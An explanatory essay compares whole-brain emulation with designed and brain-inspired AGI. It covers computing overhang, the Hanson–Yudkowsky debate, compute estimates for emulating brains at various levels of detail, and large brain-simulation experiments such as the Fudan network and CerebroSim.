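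A small circuit shows how one insight can reduce the computing so much. The lobster's stomatogastric ganglion has about thirty neurons, and its job is just to produce a rhythm. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* points out that a programmer can write a rhythm in a single line of code. Suppose a detailed model of the ganglion gives each neuron 100 compartments, each compartment takes 100 operations per step, and the model takes 10,000 steps a second. The model then needs 3 billion operations a second. A plain oscillation, calculated 100 times a second at ten operations each time, needs only 1,000, so knowing what the circuit is for cuts the computing by a factor of three million.

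This saving makes the program less faithful to the real ganglion. If a hormone changes the ganglion's rhythm, the single line of code will produce the same rhythm as before unless the programmer knew to account for the hormone. The line simulates the circuit for one purpose but does not emulate it. At some point down the table, programs are no longer copies of any particular person.

The same essay describes an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 by trial and selection. It used only 37 logic gates, apparently too few for its task, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Some of its components seem to have influenced each other through stray electrical effects. Anyone copying the circuit would have to reproduce those effects, but an engineer who knew the task could design a new circuit and ignore them.

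Byrnes expects this to hold for the cortex in general. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so anything useful a circuit does should have a description that people can understand and program. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. An instinct there might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others. It would then have survived without having a clear purpose that a programmer could identify and reproduce.

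AI researchers have also encountered this trade-off. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes Rich Sutton's conclusion from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power work best by a large margin. She separates a hard reading, on which scale is enough, from a softer one, on which methods that relied on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that relied on computation. Only the hard reading makes insight unnecessary. The softer one is mostly advice about which ideas to pursue, since someone still has to think of the general methods.

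### Why AGI need not be hard

Emulation appeals to people because it avoids having to write the software, but that doesn't show that the software would be terribly difficult to write. Someone who knew no arithmetic could build an adding machine by emulating an accountant, and that wouldn't mean arithmetic is hard. In the notation above, a low value of *K* at enormous computing power implies nothing about its value at ordinary computing power, which could be high or almost as low.

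Sandberg and Bostrom's remark that AI has no clear measure of its distance from success doesn't show that the distance is long, either. The evidence that AGI is hard has to come from the record of AI itself. Sandberg found this record discouraging in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), where he wrote that computer hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected a serial bottleneck, in which each idea has to wait for the results of the previous experiment, so ten thousand researchers working for one year probably can't beat a thousand working for ten. This was a reasonable reading at the time, but it predates almost all the progress that came from training large neural networks.

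### Computing overhang

Sandberg was summarising a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), starts from a forecast that several well-known researchers had made in various forms. They predicted that cheap hardware would exceed the computing power of the human brain within a few decades, that the software would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right and the software came late.

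The answer follows from the quantities in Sandberg's later model of emulation. A project with budget *B*, in a year when a dollar buys *M*(*T*) of computing power, can run

*N* = *M*(*T*) × *B* / *C*

copies of a system that needs computing power *C*. If hardware is the last thing to arrive, someone starts the first system as soon as they can afford it, and *N* is 1. If software is last, hardware has gone on improving in the meantime. With computing power per dollar doubling every two years, a delay of twenty years gives ten doublings, so the same budget runs 1,024 copies. This surplus is a computing overhang. Salamon (2011) notes that the owner could also spend it on speed, and run the system far faster than a person thinks.

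Sandberg concluded from this that people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI early, with growth that at first only keeps pace with hardware, while pessimists should expect it late and very suddenly. He found it hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that comes late but smoothly.

The formula applies to emulation too, because it does not depend on where the software comes from. If the neuroscience is ready twenty years after the computers, the first person emulated could be copied into a thousand people within days. Sandberg had suggested speeding up scanning and emulation research so that emulations would arrive while hardware was still scarce. He saw that the plan could fail if the neuroscience stalled, because emulation would then create the same hardware overhang as late AI.

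An emulation gets its knowledge from the scan, but a designed AI that has to be trained needs a large computer to learn on, and that computer is still available when training ends. Suppose training takes three months and uses as many operations as one copy would use in 10,000 years. The same computer could then run 40,000 copies at once. So even an AGI that is trained as soon as someone can afford it may arrive in large numbers. The 2010 scenario, in which the first system has no hardware to spare, therefore fits emulation better.

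An overhang can also grow after the first systems exist. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* considers AI systems that improve their own software on existing hardware. Lowering *C* raises *N* just as buying chips does, but requires no new hardware.

### Brain-inspired AI as an intermediate route

An engineer can also take a few of the brain's methods and invent the rest. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, discussed building software from the bottom up, as brains do, and asked how long it would be before neuroscientists knew enough for this to work. Eth calls the result neuromorphic AGI and treats it as a third route, alongside emulation and AGI designed from scratch.

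Designing a brain-inspired AGI may well be a shorter route than emulation, because it needs less of the same knowledge. Suppose an emulation needs twenty facts about the brain, and researchers have a 90% chance of knowing each one by a certain date, independently of the others. The chance that they know all twenty is about 12%. If a brain-inspired design needs only five of those facts, the chance is about 59%. An emulation project might also produce such a design by accident. A team that could not measure some mechanism might fill the gap with an artificial network and train the whole model until it performed well. This training would make the model more capable, but no more like the person they had scanned.

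According to Eth, Bostrom considers brain-inspired AGI the most dangerous of the three routes. It would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and so harder to align with human values, and it would lack the compassion of an emulated person. Because work on emulation also helps the brain-inspired route, Bostrom has suggested that it might be better to promote designed AI even if emulation would be safer. Eth accepts this as a general rule but makes an exception for nanoscale probes, which he thinks would help emulation more than they would help brain-inspired AGI.

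Byrnes makes the most far-reaching case for the intermediate route. He thinks human intelligence will be easier to understand than a worm's whole nervous system because we know what human intelligence does, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, whereas any quirk of the worm's neurons might be an accident or might serve a need that arises once in five generations. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that training the missing algorithm from scratch would also take only about one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. If the researchers got stuck, they could look up the brain's solution in some 100,000 existing papers, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". He does not defend the hardware figure in that essay,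 and his other claims depend on whether the cortex has a compact algorithm that nobody has found.

Both parts of that claim are open to dispute. In *A lightly-edited email conversation*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone says "one algorithm" could mean that areas of cortex share a learning rule, that they run the same computation from moment to moment, or merely that they communicate in the same way. Artificial networks usually have one learning rule throughout, and that rule produces a huge number of different computations. If areas of cortex share only a learning rule, the rule may be compact while the signals that train each area are not, and a designer would need both.

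Others think researchers have already found much of the algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* also describes the brain as running a simple, general learning algorithm, but notes that some deep learning systems develop internal representations like those in the corresponding regions of cortex. The similarity is suggestive, though two different learning methods can produce similar representations of the same images. A reader's comment on *Foom and Doom 1* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes a brain-inspired design that would require no new facts about neurons. He would keep artificial networks but train them differently, using extremely large networks, very large adjustments at each step, and small but varied sets of data,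 because he thinks brains generalise well for similar reasons.

### What a wiring map would give away

Even if partial knowledge of the brain leads to brain-inspired AI, mapping brains may not speed it up. The usual argument is that a map of an adult cortex mostly records what that brain has learned. In the notation of the previous section, the map gives the synaptic strengths *w* at a single moment, while the learning algorithm lies in the rule *h* that changes them. A synapse could have reached a strength of 0.7 through many different histories under many different rules. Likewise, it would be hard to work out a language model's training program from its weights.

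Maps may be more informative about what a brain wants. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, complain that the fragments mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They hope maps of those circuits would help AI designers choose better goals for their systems. Even good maps need a lot of interpretation. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who work on such maps, expect AI to drive much of the progress in turning them into simulations, and want it to help redefine what it means to "understand" a brain.

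The reply is convincing for wiring but not for emulation as a whole. An emulation that can learn needs *h*, which is what a designer of brain-like AI would want. The designer might get it only as an unreadable list of millions of measurements, which would be less useful than a principle. Even so, a project that only maps the wiring reveals much less to that designer than one that gets an emulation to learn.

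### Hanson and Yudkowsky on which comes first

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these routes on a blog in late 2008, with guest posts by Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson expected emulation to arrive before designed AI, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse. They mainly debated whether a small team's AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else, but that disagreement bears directly on which route would come first.

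Hanson thought that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate slowly across a large community. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. They had the key ideas years before almost anyone else and used their own tools to improve those tools, but they never became radically productive. They lost most of their funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. If AGI also needs thousands of small insights, designing it will be slow, and copying a brain becomes attractive because the brain already contains their equivalents, accumulated through evolution.

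Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky makes a related criticism of Hanson's model of an economy of emulations. In the model, the economy doubles within months because computers can become skilled workers, but no worker is smarter than a human or able to invent one who is.

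Engelbart's story is good evidence that a few key ideas are not enough for people using tools, but it is weaker evidence about systems that can change how they think. Eth also points out a difficulty for Hanson's position. The world of *The Age of Em* can come about only if emulations become cheaper than human workers, and the economy settles down around them, before anyone builds another kind of AGI. Many of those emulations would be fast, capable researchers with strong reasons to build such an AGI, so emulation could come first and soon be overtaken.

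### Emulation as a hedge

*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) offers a reason to work on emulation even for people who expect designed AI to reach human level first. It builds on Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument about effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law at its best. Much of this growth comes from increases in spending that cannot continue. A computing cluster costing $100 billion to $1 trillion is close to the most anyone could pay for, so growth should slow sharply after the early 2030s. Koene argues that if AGI has not arrived by then, it will depend on new insights, which may well have to come from the brain.

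He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because he thinks intelligence depends on brain regions with different algorithms working together. A model of a scanned circuit would let researchers follow one thought from beginning to end, so they could test causes where they now have mostly correlations.

Koene's hedge, though, is largely the intermediate route. He wants emulation for the design insight it would yield, whereas copying the brain was attractive because it needed so little of that insight. An emulation project that succeeded on his terms would probably lead to brain-inspired AI, the outcome that worries Bostrom and Eth. Sandberg welcomed this side effect in 2010 because early insights would bring AI while hardware was still scarce. That reason is weaker in Koene's scenario, where the insights arrive after the largest build-up of computers in history.

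## Calculations of the computing power an emulation needs

A computer big enough to run an emulation may already exist, or may be far out of reach, depending on how much of the brain it has to track. Once someone has chosen a level of detail, the rest is multiplication. They count the parts of the brain at that level, multiply by the arithmetic operations each part needs in one time step, and multiply again by the number of steps in a second:

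*C* = parts × operations per part per step × steps per second.

These calculations estimate computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, performed per second. They assume that the emulation runs as fast as a living brain. An emulation running at a tenth of that speed would need a tenth of the FLOP/s but just as much memory, because the computer would still have to store the state of every part.

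### The 2008 table

Sandberg and Bostrom made this calculation for most of their eleven levels of detail. They gave no processing figure for the two coarsest levels or for quantum interactions, so the table covers levels 3 to 10.

| Level | What the model tracks | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Storage in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 1 | 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
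| 4 | Spiking neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 5 | Electrophysiology: voltages and ion channels | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 6 | Metabolites and signalling chemicals | 10<sup>18</sup> concentrations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
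| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10<sup>19</sup> concentrations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10<sup>20</sup> states | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10<sup>21</sup> states | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
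| 10 | Individual molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

People usually quote a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s, which covers levels 3 to 9. As the model gets finer between those levels, the number of parts grows by eight orders of magnitude, the operations per part by three and the steps per second by four, for a total of fifteen. Finer models need more steps per second because each step must be shorter than the fastest event being simulated. For the motion of molecules, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10<sup>15</sup> steps per second.

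These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and some don't follow from their own inputs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that the factors for spiking neurons multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, not the printed 10<sup>18</sup>. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom label the 1,000 operations as per millisecond; if so, the row should be 10<sup>21</sup>. An appendix to their report puts a nearly identical model at 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, apparently because it treats the operations for one millisecond as the operations for one second. It also gives that model 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits of memory, though the inputs, 10<sup>15</sup> compartments of 14 bytes each, give about 10<sup>17</sup> bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the storage range. These errors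 are small compared with a range of fifteen orders of magnitude, but they are a reason not to rely on any single row.

Most participants in the workshop poll favoured levels 4 to 6, which narrows the range to between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, still a ten-million-fold range. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9 until researchers had learned what they could safely leave out. John Fiala, whose list of levels Sandberg and Bostrom adapted, thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and expected that capturing everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute would take level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended.

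An emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings, but simulating these takes comparatively little computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed simulation of the body's muscles needs around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and a world convincing to all the senses needs several times that. Together they need about a thousandth of the computing power estimated for spiking neurons. Smaller brains also need less. A macaque has about 14% as many synapses as a human and a mouse about 0.1%, so if computing power scales with the number of synapses, emulating a mouse brain takes about a thousandth of the computing power of a human brain at the same level of detail.

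### Point neurons and five-compartment neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two cases in more detail, and they think many current modelling efforts fall between them. In the simpler case, each neuron is a single point with one voltage, and each spike that reaches a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve. In the more complex case, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. Frequent spikes also weaken or strengthen its synapses for up to a few seconds.

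A point neuron takes only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond to simulate, so all 86 billion neurons need at most about 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The synapses need far more, because even one operation per synapse in each time step of a tenth of a millisecond adds 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

Synapses dominate the five-compartment case as well. A 2026 memo on emulation takes the cost of each part from the data that Zanichelli and colleagues published with their report, and the sum is easy to check:

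- neurons: 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 345 operations × 10<sup>4</sup> steps ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8 operations × 10<sup>4</sup> steps ≈ 1.36 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s
- total: about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

The synapses account for 98% of the total, at 80,000 operations per second each. The estimate for the neurons also looks reasonable. It works out at 69 operations per compartment per step, or 690 per millisecond, and Zanichelli and colleagues quote between a few hundred and well over a thousand for a Hodgkin–Huxley model. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. At that speed, the emulation would need roughly 200,000 chips.

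This is about a seven-hundredth of the 10<sup>22</sup> in the 2008 table, though both figures describe neurons with compartments and ion channels. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10,000 per neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues allow five. They follow Carlsmith in thinking that two to five are enough in many situations, but say that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Synapses account for most of the computation, so extra compartments make little difference at first. Fifty per neuron would raise the total by about a fifth, 500 would triple it, and 10,000 would raise it more than fortyfold.

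Neither case is an upper limit, since both leave out long-term learning, glial cells and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. The estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a finished model. Fitting the model to experimental data could also take a great deal of computing power, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

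### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

On current hardware, an emulation that updated every synapse at every step would leave most of the chips' arithmetic units idle, because the data could not reach them fast enough. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, the speed of reading memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, this compounds to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that entered use in 2024, has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

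A brain model suffers badly from this because it does so little with each number it fetches. In the five-compartment case, each synapse takes up 16 bytes. The computer has to read all of them ten thousand times a second to perform eight operations on each synapse:

1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 16 bytes × 10<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> bytes per second.

An H100 reads its memory at about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second, so reading the data fast enough would take about 9 million chips, more than forty times as many as the arithmetic needs. The memo considers a tenfold reduction from keeping related data close together, which would still leave 900,000 chips.

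Adding chips does not solve the problem of the links between them, and can make it worse. Each neuron has about 2,000 synapses, which may be spread over hundreds of chips, and when it fires, the signal has to reach all of those synapses in time. In a step-by-step simulation, every chip also has to finish each step before the next can begin, ten thousand times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, who found that memory speed and delays in the links were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation they studied.

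### Computing only the active synapses

Most of these updates accomplish very little. A neuron in the cortex fires perhaps one to five times a second, and between spikes the state of its synapses simply drifts back towards rest. If some quantity *s* at a synapse fades with a time constant τ, then after a time *t*

*s*(*t*) = *s*(0) × *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>.

A program can therefore ignore the synapse until the next spike arrives and then calculate its new value in one step. This method is called event-driven simulation. The memo counts about 100 operations for each update, because exponentials take more work than additions. At one spike per second, each synapse then needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

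The computation needed for the whole simulation falls by much less than 800-fold. Voltages in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron change continuously and have no comparable shortcut, so the neurons still need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s and now account for most of the computation. In theory, the total falls about 44-fold. The memo gives an expected reduction of 10- to 50-fold in practice, because the chips also have to sort and pass on spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the advantage shrinks in dense networks with high firing rates, and that simulation software for AI chips still mostly lacks the operations this method needs.

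Event-driven simulation also removes most of the memory traffic, but an idle synapse takes up as many bytes as a busy one, so memory capacity becomes the limit. The memo doubles the space per synapse to make room for long-term learning variables, whose update rules nobody yet knows. It then recovers some of that space by storing many of the numbers less precisely. The total is about 3.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or 3.5 petabytes, which fills around 40,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

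The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips and its lowest is 10,000. Both assume that a programmer can also delete perhaps half to nine-tenths of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. Nobody has shown this for a biologically detailed brain model, so 40,000 chips is the safer figure.

Intel's Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories designed for event-driven work, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but enough synapses would take more than 1,300.

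### The largest machines of 2026

The fastest supercomputer on the public TOP500 ranking is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which reached 2.198 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on the standard test (TOP500, 2026). All 500 machines on the November list together reached 1.957 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That combined figure is slightly more than a five-compartment brain needs when the program updates every synapse at every step, though the comparison is rough. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than a brain model probably needs, but its large, regular blocks of arithmetic suit these machines much better than a brain's scattered connections do.

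AI companies have far more computing power than this. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data centres had the combined computing power of 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Two sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, accounted for 2.12 million of that total. If arithmetic were the only limit, those two sites could run ten step-by-step emulations at once. Memory traffic would reduce that to two at best, and perhaps to none. If the emulations were event-driven and needed 40,000 chips each, the two sites could run about fifty.

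H100-equivalents mainly measure arithmetic, however, and newer chips hold more memory. The American supercomputer Lux has just over 4,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). In total it has 1.1 petabytes of memory and 3.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The memo's most optimistic case needs 1 petabyte and about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, so a machine ranked 14th in the world could just about run a human brain if every favourable assumption held.

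Even the largest AI data centres lack the computing power for a finer model. If each of the 15.8 million H100-equivalents performs 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, together they supply about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which is a tenth of the 2008 figure for electrophysiology and a ten-thousandth of the figure for metabolites. Whether hardware limits human emulation therefore depends almost entirely on how detailed the model is.

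The computing power needed is clearer for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern AI chip could run either of their models for the worm *C. elegans* or the fruit fly. The short summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) gives experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### Matching the brain's abilities by any method

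AGI has to do what people can do, but it doesn't have to work the way a brain does. Carlsmith therefore asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s would be needed. Both judgements assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

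Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals that pass through synapses. With 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, one spike per second at each and between 1 and 100 operations per spike, the brain needs about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. He finds a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible. At 100 operations per spike, the calculation matches the one for synapses in an event-driven emulation. The emulation needs more computing power because it also calculates the voltages inside every neuron ten thousand times a second. A designed system can leave those voltages out if it works just as well without them.

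Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job engineers can already do. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who presented versions of it between 1988 and 1999. He compared the retina with computer programs that process images in similar ways, and estimated that it does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second. Scaling up to the whole brain multiplies this by about 100,000, to 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. Carlsmith gives this method less weight. The retina may not be typical of the brain, and a program that detects edges and motion may not do everything a retina does. Some recent deep neural network models of retinal neurons point to higher numbers.

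Landauer's principle gives a physical upper bound by setting a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most around 10<sup>22</sup> bits a second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this, though he does not think the argument is airtight. If he is right, the estimates of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for metabolites and 10<sup>43</sup> for individual molecules reflect the computing power needed to imitate the brain's chemistry on a machine that works differently, rather than how much useful computing the brain does.

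Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough to cross the river, but not how few would do. Similarly, an AGI might need much less than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. An emulation's internal steps, however, must match the brain's at the chosen level. Moravec's and Carlsmith's figures therefore apply to AGI, and the table of levels applies to emulation. AGI could be feasible on hardware that is too slow for emulation.

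The two kinds of estimate differ greatly. One H100 can in theory perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on the dense matrix arithmetic that AI systems mostly use, so Carlsmith's central figure corresponds to about one chip, compared with tens of thousands for the five-compartment emulation. Some of this gap is artificial, since Carlsmith assumes as much memory as the task requires. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would fill the memory of more than 2,000 H100s, though an AGI might not need to store that much.

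An AGI that has to be trained also needs a large computer to learn on. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times more. Copying a trained brain avoids the computation for training, but fitting the model to its data takes an unknown amount of computation.

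### Which level is enough

These calculations cannot show which level of detail is sufficient, because the level is one of their inputs. Simulating spiking neurons takes less computing power than simulating molecules, but that is not evidence that spiking neurons capture a mind or that a mind can do without molecular detail. Carlsmith found that experts' answers depended heavily on where they started. Some started with simple models that had had some success and asked for proof that more detail was necessary. Others started with the brain's full complexity and asked for proof that any given simplification was harmless. Neither proof exists, so both groups can keep their starting points.

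Byrnes's objection to copying without understanding also applies to the hardware estimates. Choosing a row of the table requires some test of function, but the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith's project that for most of the brain, nobody knows what the circuits are doing.

To find out which details matter, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modelling a small nervous system at the finest resolution possible and then simplifying the model until its behaviour noticeably changes. The computing power for this may already exist. If the computing power needed were proportional to the number of neurons, emulating a worm with 302 neurons at the level of metabolites would take about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, or roughly a seventieth of LineShine's speed. But the experiment can only test the importance of details included in the original model, and nobody has measured the concentrations and reaction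 rates needed for a metabolite-level model of the worm.

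## Experiments with simulated brains

Supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody has faithfully emulated a worm with 302 neurons. If hardware were the last thing missing, Sandberg and Bostrom would expect nearly the opposite order, with small animals emulated before larger ones.

The human-sized networks ran on huge machines but used very little information about any actual brain. Models of worms and flies start from a real wiring diagram and can run on one modern chip. If hardware is what limits emulation, these small models should already be good.

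### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project started on 1 July 2005 with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the project used the machine to simulate a column of rat cortex at the level of ion channels. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* described its aim as a complete simulation of the human brain, which scientists would use much as pilots use a flight simulator.

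Neither project came close. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says several of its goals proved harder to reach than expected. One of its partial rat models had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's brain. Researchers at Jülich in Germany later built a spiking model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*. A real hemisphere has about 8 billion neurons, so each neuron in the model represented more than two thousand real ones. These results are hard to interpret as a test of hardware because the computers and the brain data were both inadequate, though the computers have since largely caught up.

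### Human-sized networks

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, built at Fudan University in Shanghai. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, the graphics processors that also train most AI systems. The wiring came from scans of one person, the paper's corresponding author.

The scans divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks. The team gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, or roughly 800,000 neurons for a block of cortex. They used another type of scan, a diffusion scan, which tracks water moving along nerve fibres, to set the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The program then drew the individual connections at random according to those probabilities. Diffusion scans also cannot show which way a fibre carries its signals. The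 network therefore reproduces this person's brain only at the scale of large bundles of fibres, not at the scale of synapses.

Each neuron in the model is a single point with one voltage, four types of synapse and random background noise. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired thirty times a second. The higher rate was slower because every extra spike has to travel between chips. Even at the faster speed, simulating one night's sleep would take three weeks. That rules out testing how a brain changes overnight, and the model also lacks the learning rules such a test would need.

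Lu and colleagues compared the network with functional MRI, a scan that tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. With the person at rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the fitting procedure kept adjusting the synapses to follow the recording. They also fitted a much smaller network, then drew the full network's synaptic strengths from the fitted distributions.

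Their other test comes closer to behaviour. The same person looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The model has no eyes, so the team drove its primary visual area until the simulated signal there matched the recorded one, then let the activity spread. The correlation between simulated and real signals averaged 0.53 across the whole brain, but was only 0.35 in the brainstem. A statistical model trained on the person's real brain activity then predicted the ratings from the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the true ratings, which accounts for about a third of the variation. But the input came from the person's own visual cortex during the same task, so it may have carried some information about the ratings. A useful control would be to predict the ratings from the visual cortex recordings alone. In their commentary *On the path toward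 brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) call the run an important computational milestone, but say such experiments can only paint the brain "in broad strokes".

Hardware did constrain the Fudan team. They list memory and communication bandwidth among their limitations, and they gave each neuron at most about 1,000 synapses on average, whereas a real neuron may have 10,000. Wang and Aimone estimate that the model had about a tenth of the brain's synapses, assuming the brain has a quadrillion. If it has 170 trillion, the figure used in the calculations above, the model had more than a quarter. Wang and Aimone judged that the largest computers were already close to being able to model every synapse.

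*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) came close to the scale of a human brain, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. The program sustained 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak. Most of the arithmetic units were idle, as the earlier calculations of memory traffic would suggest.

The wiring method is much the same as Fudan's. Because it draws synapses at random, the program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random-number seed when the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. A real person's synapses could not be regenerated from a seed, and synapses that changed with experience would also need to be stored. An emulation of a real brain would therefore need more memory than a random network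 of the same size.

Feng and colleagues left plasticity out of their model because, they said, biologists do not know enough to set the parameters of learning across a whole brain. To demonstrate the model, they compared the firing of 5,638 neurons from four blocks of cortex under normal and epileptic conditions. The epileptic neurons fired in more irregular clusters. The comparison may be useful for studying epilepsy, but it doesn't involve anything the brain being simulated had learned.

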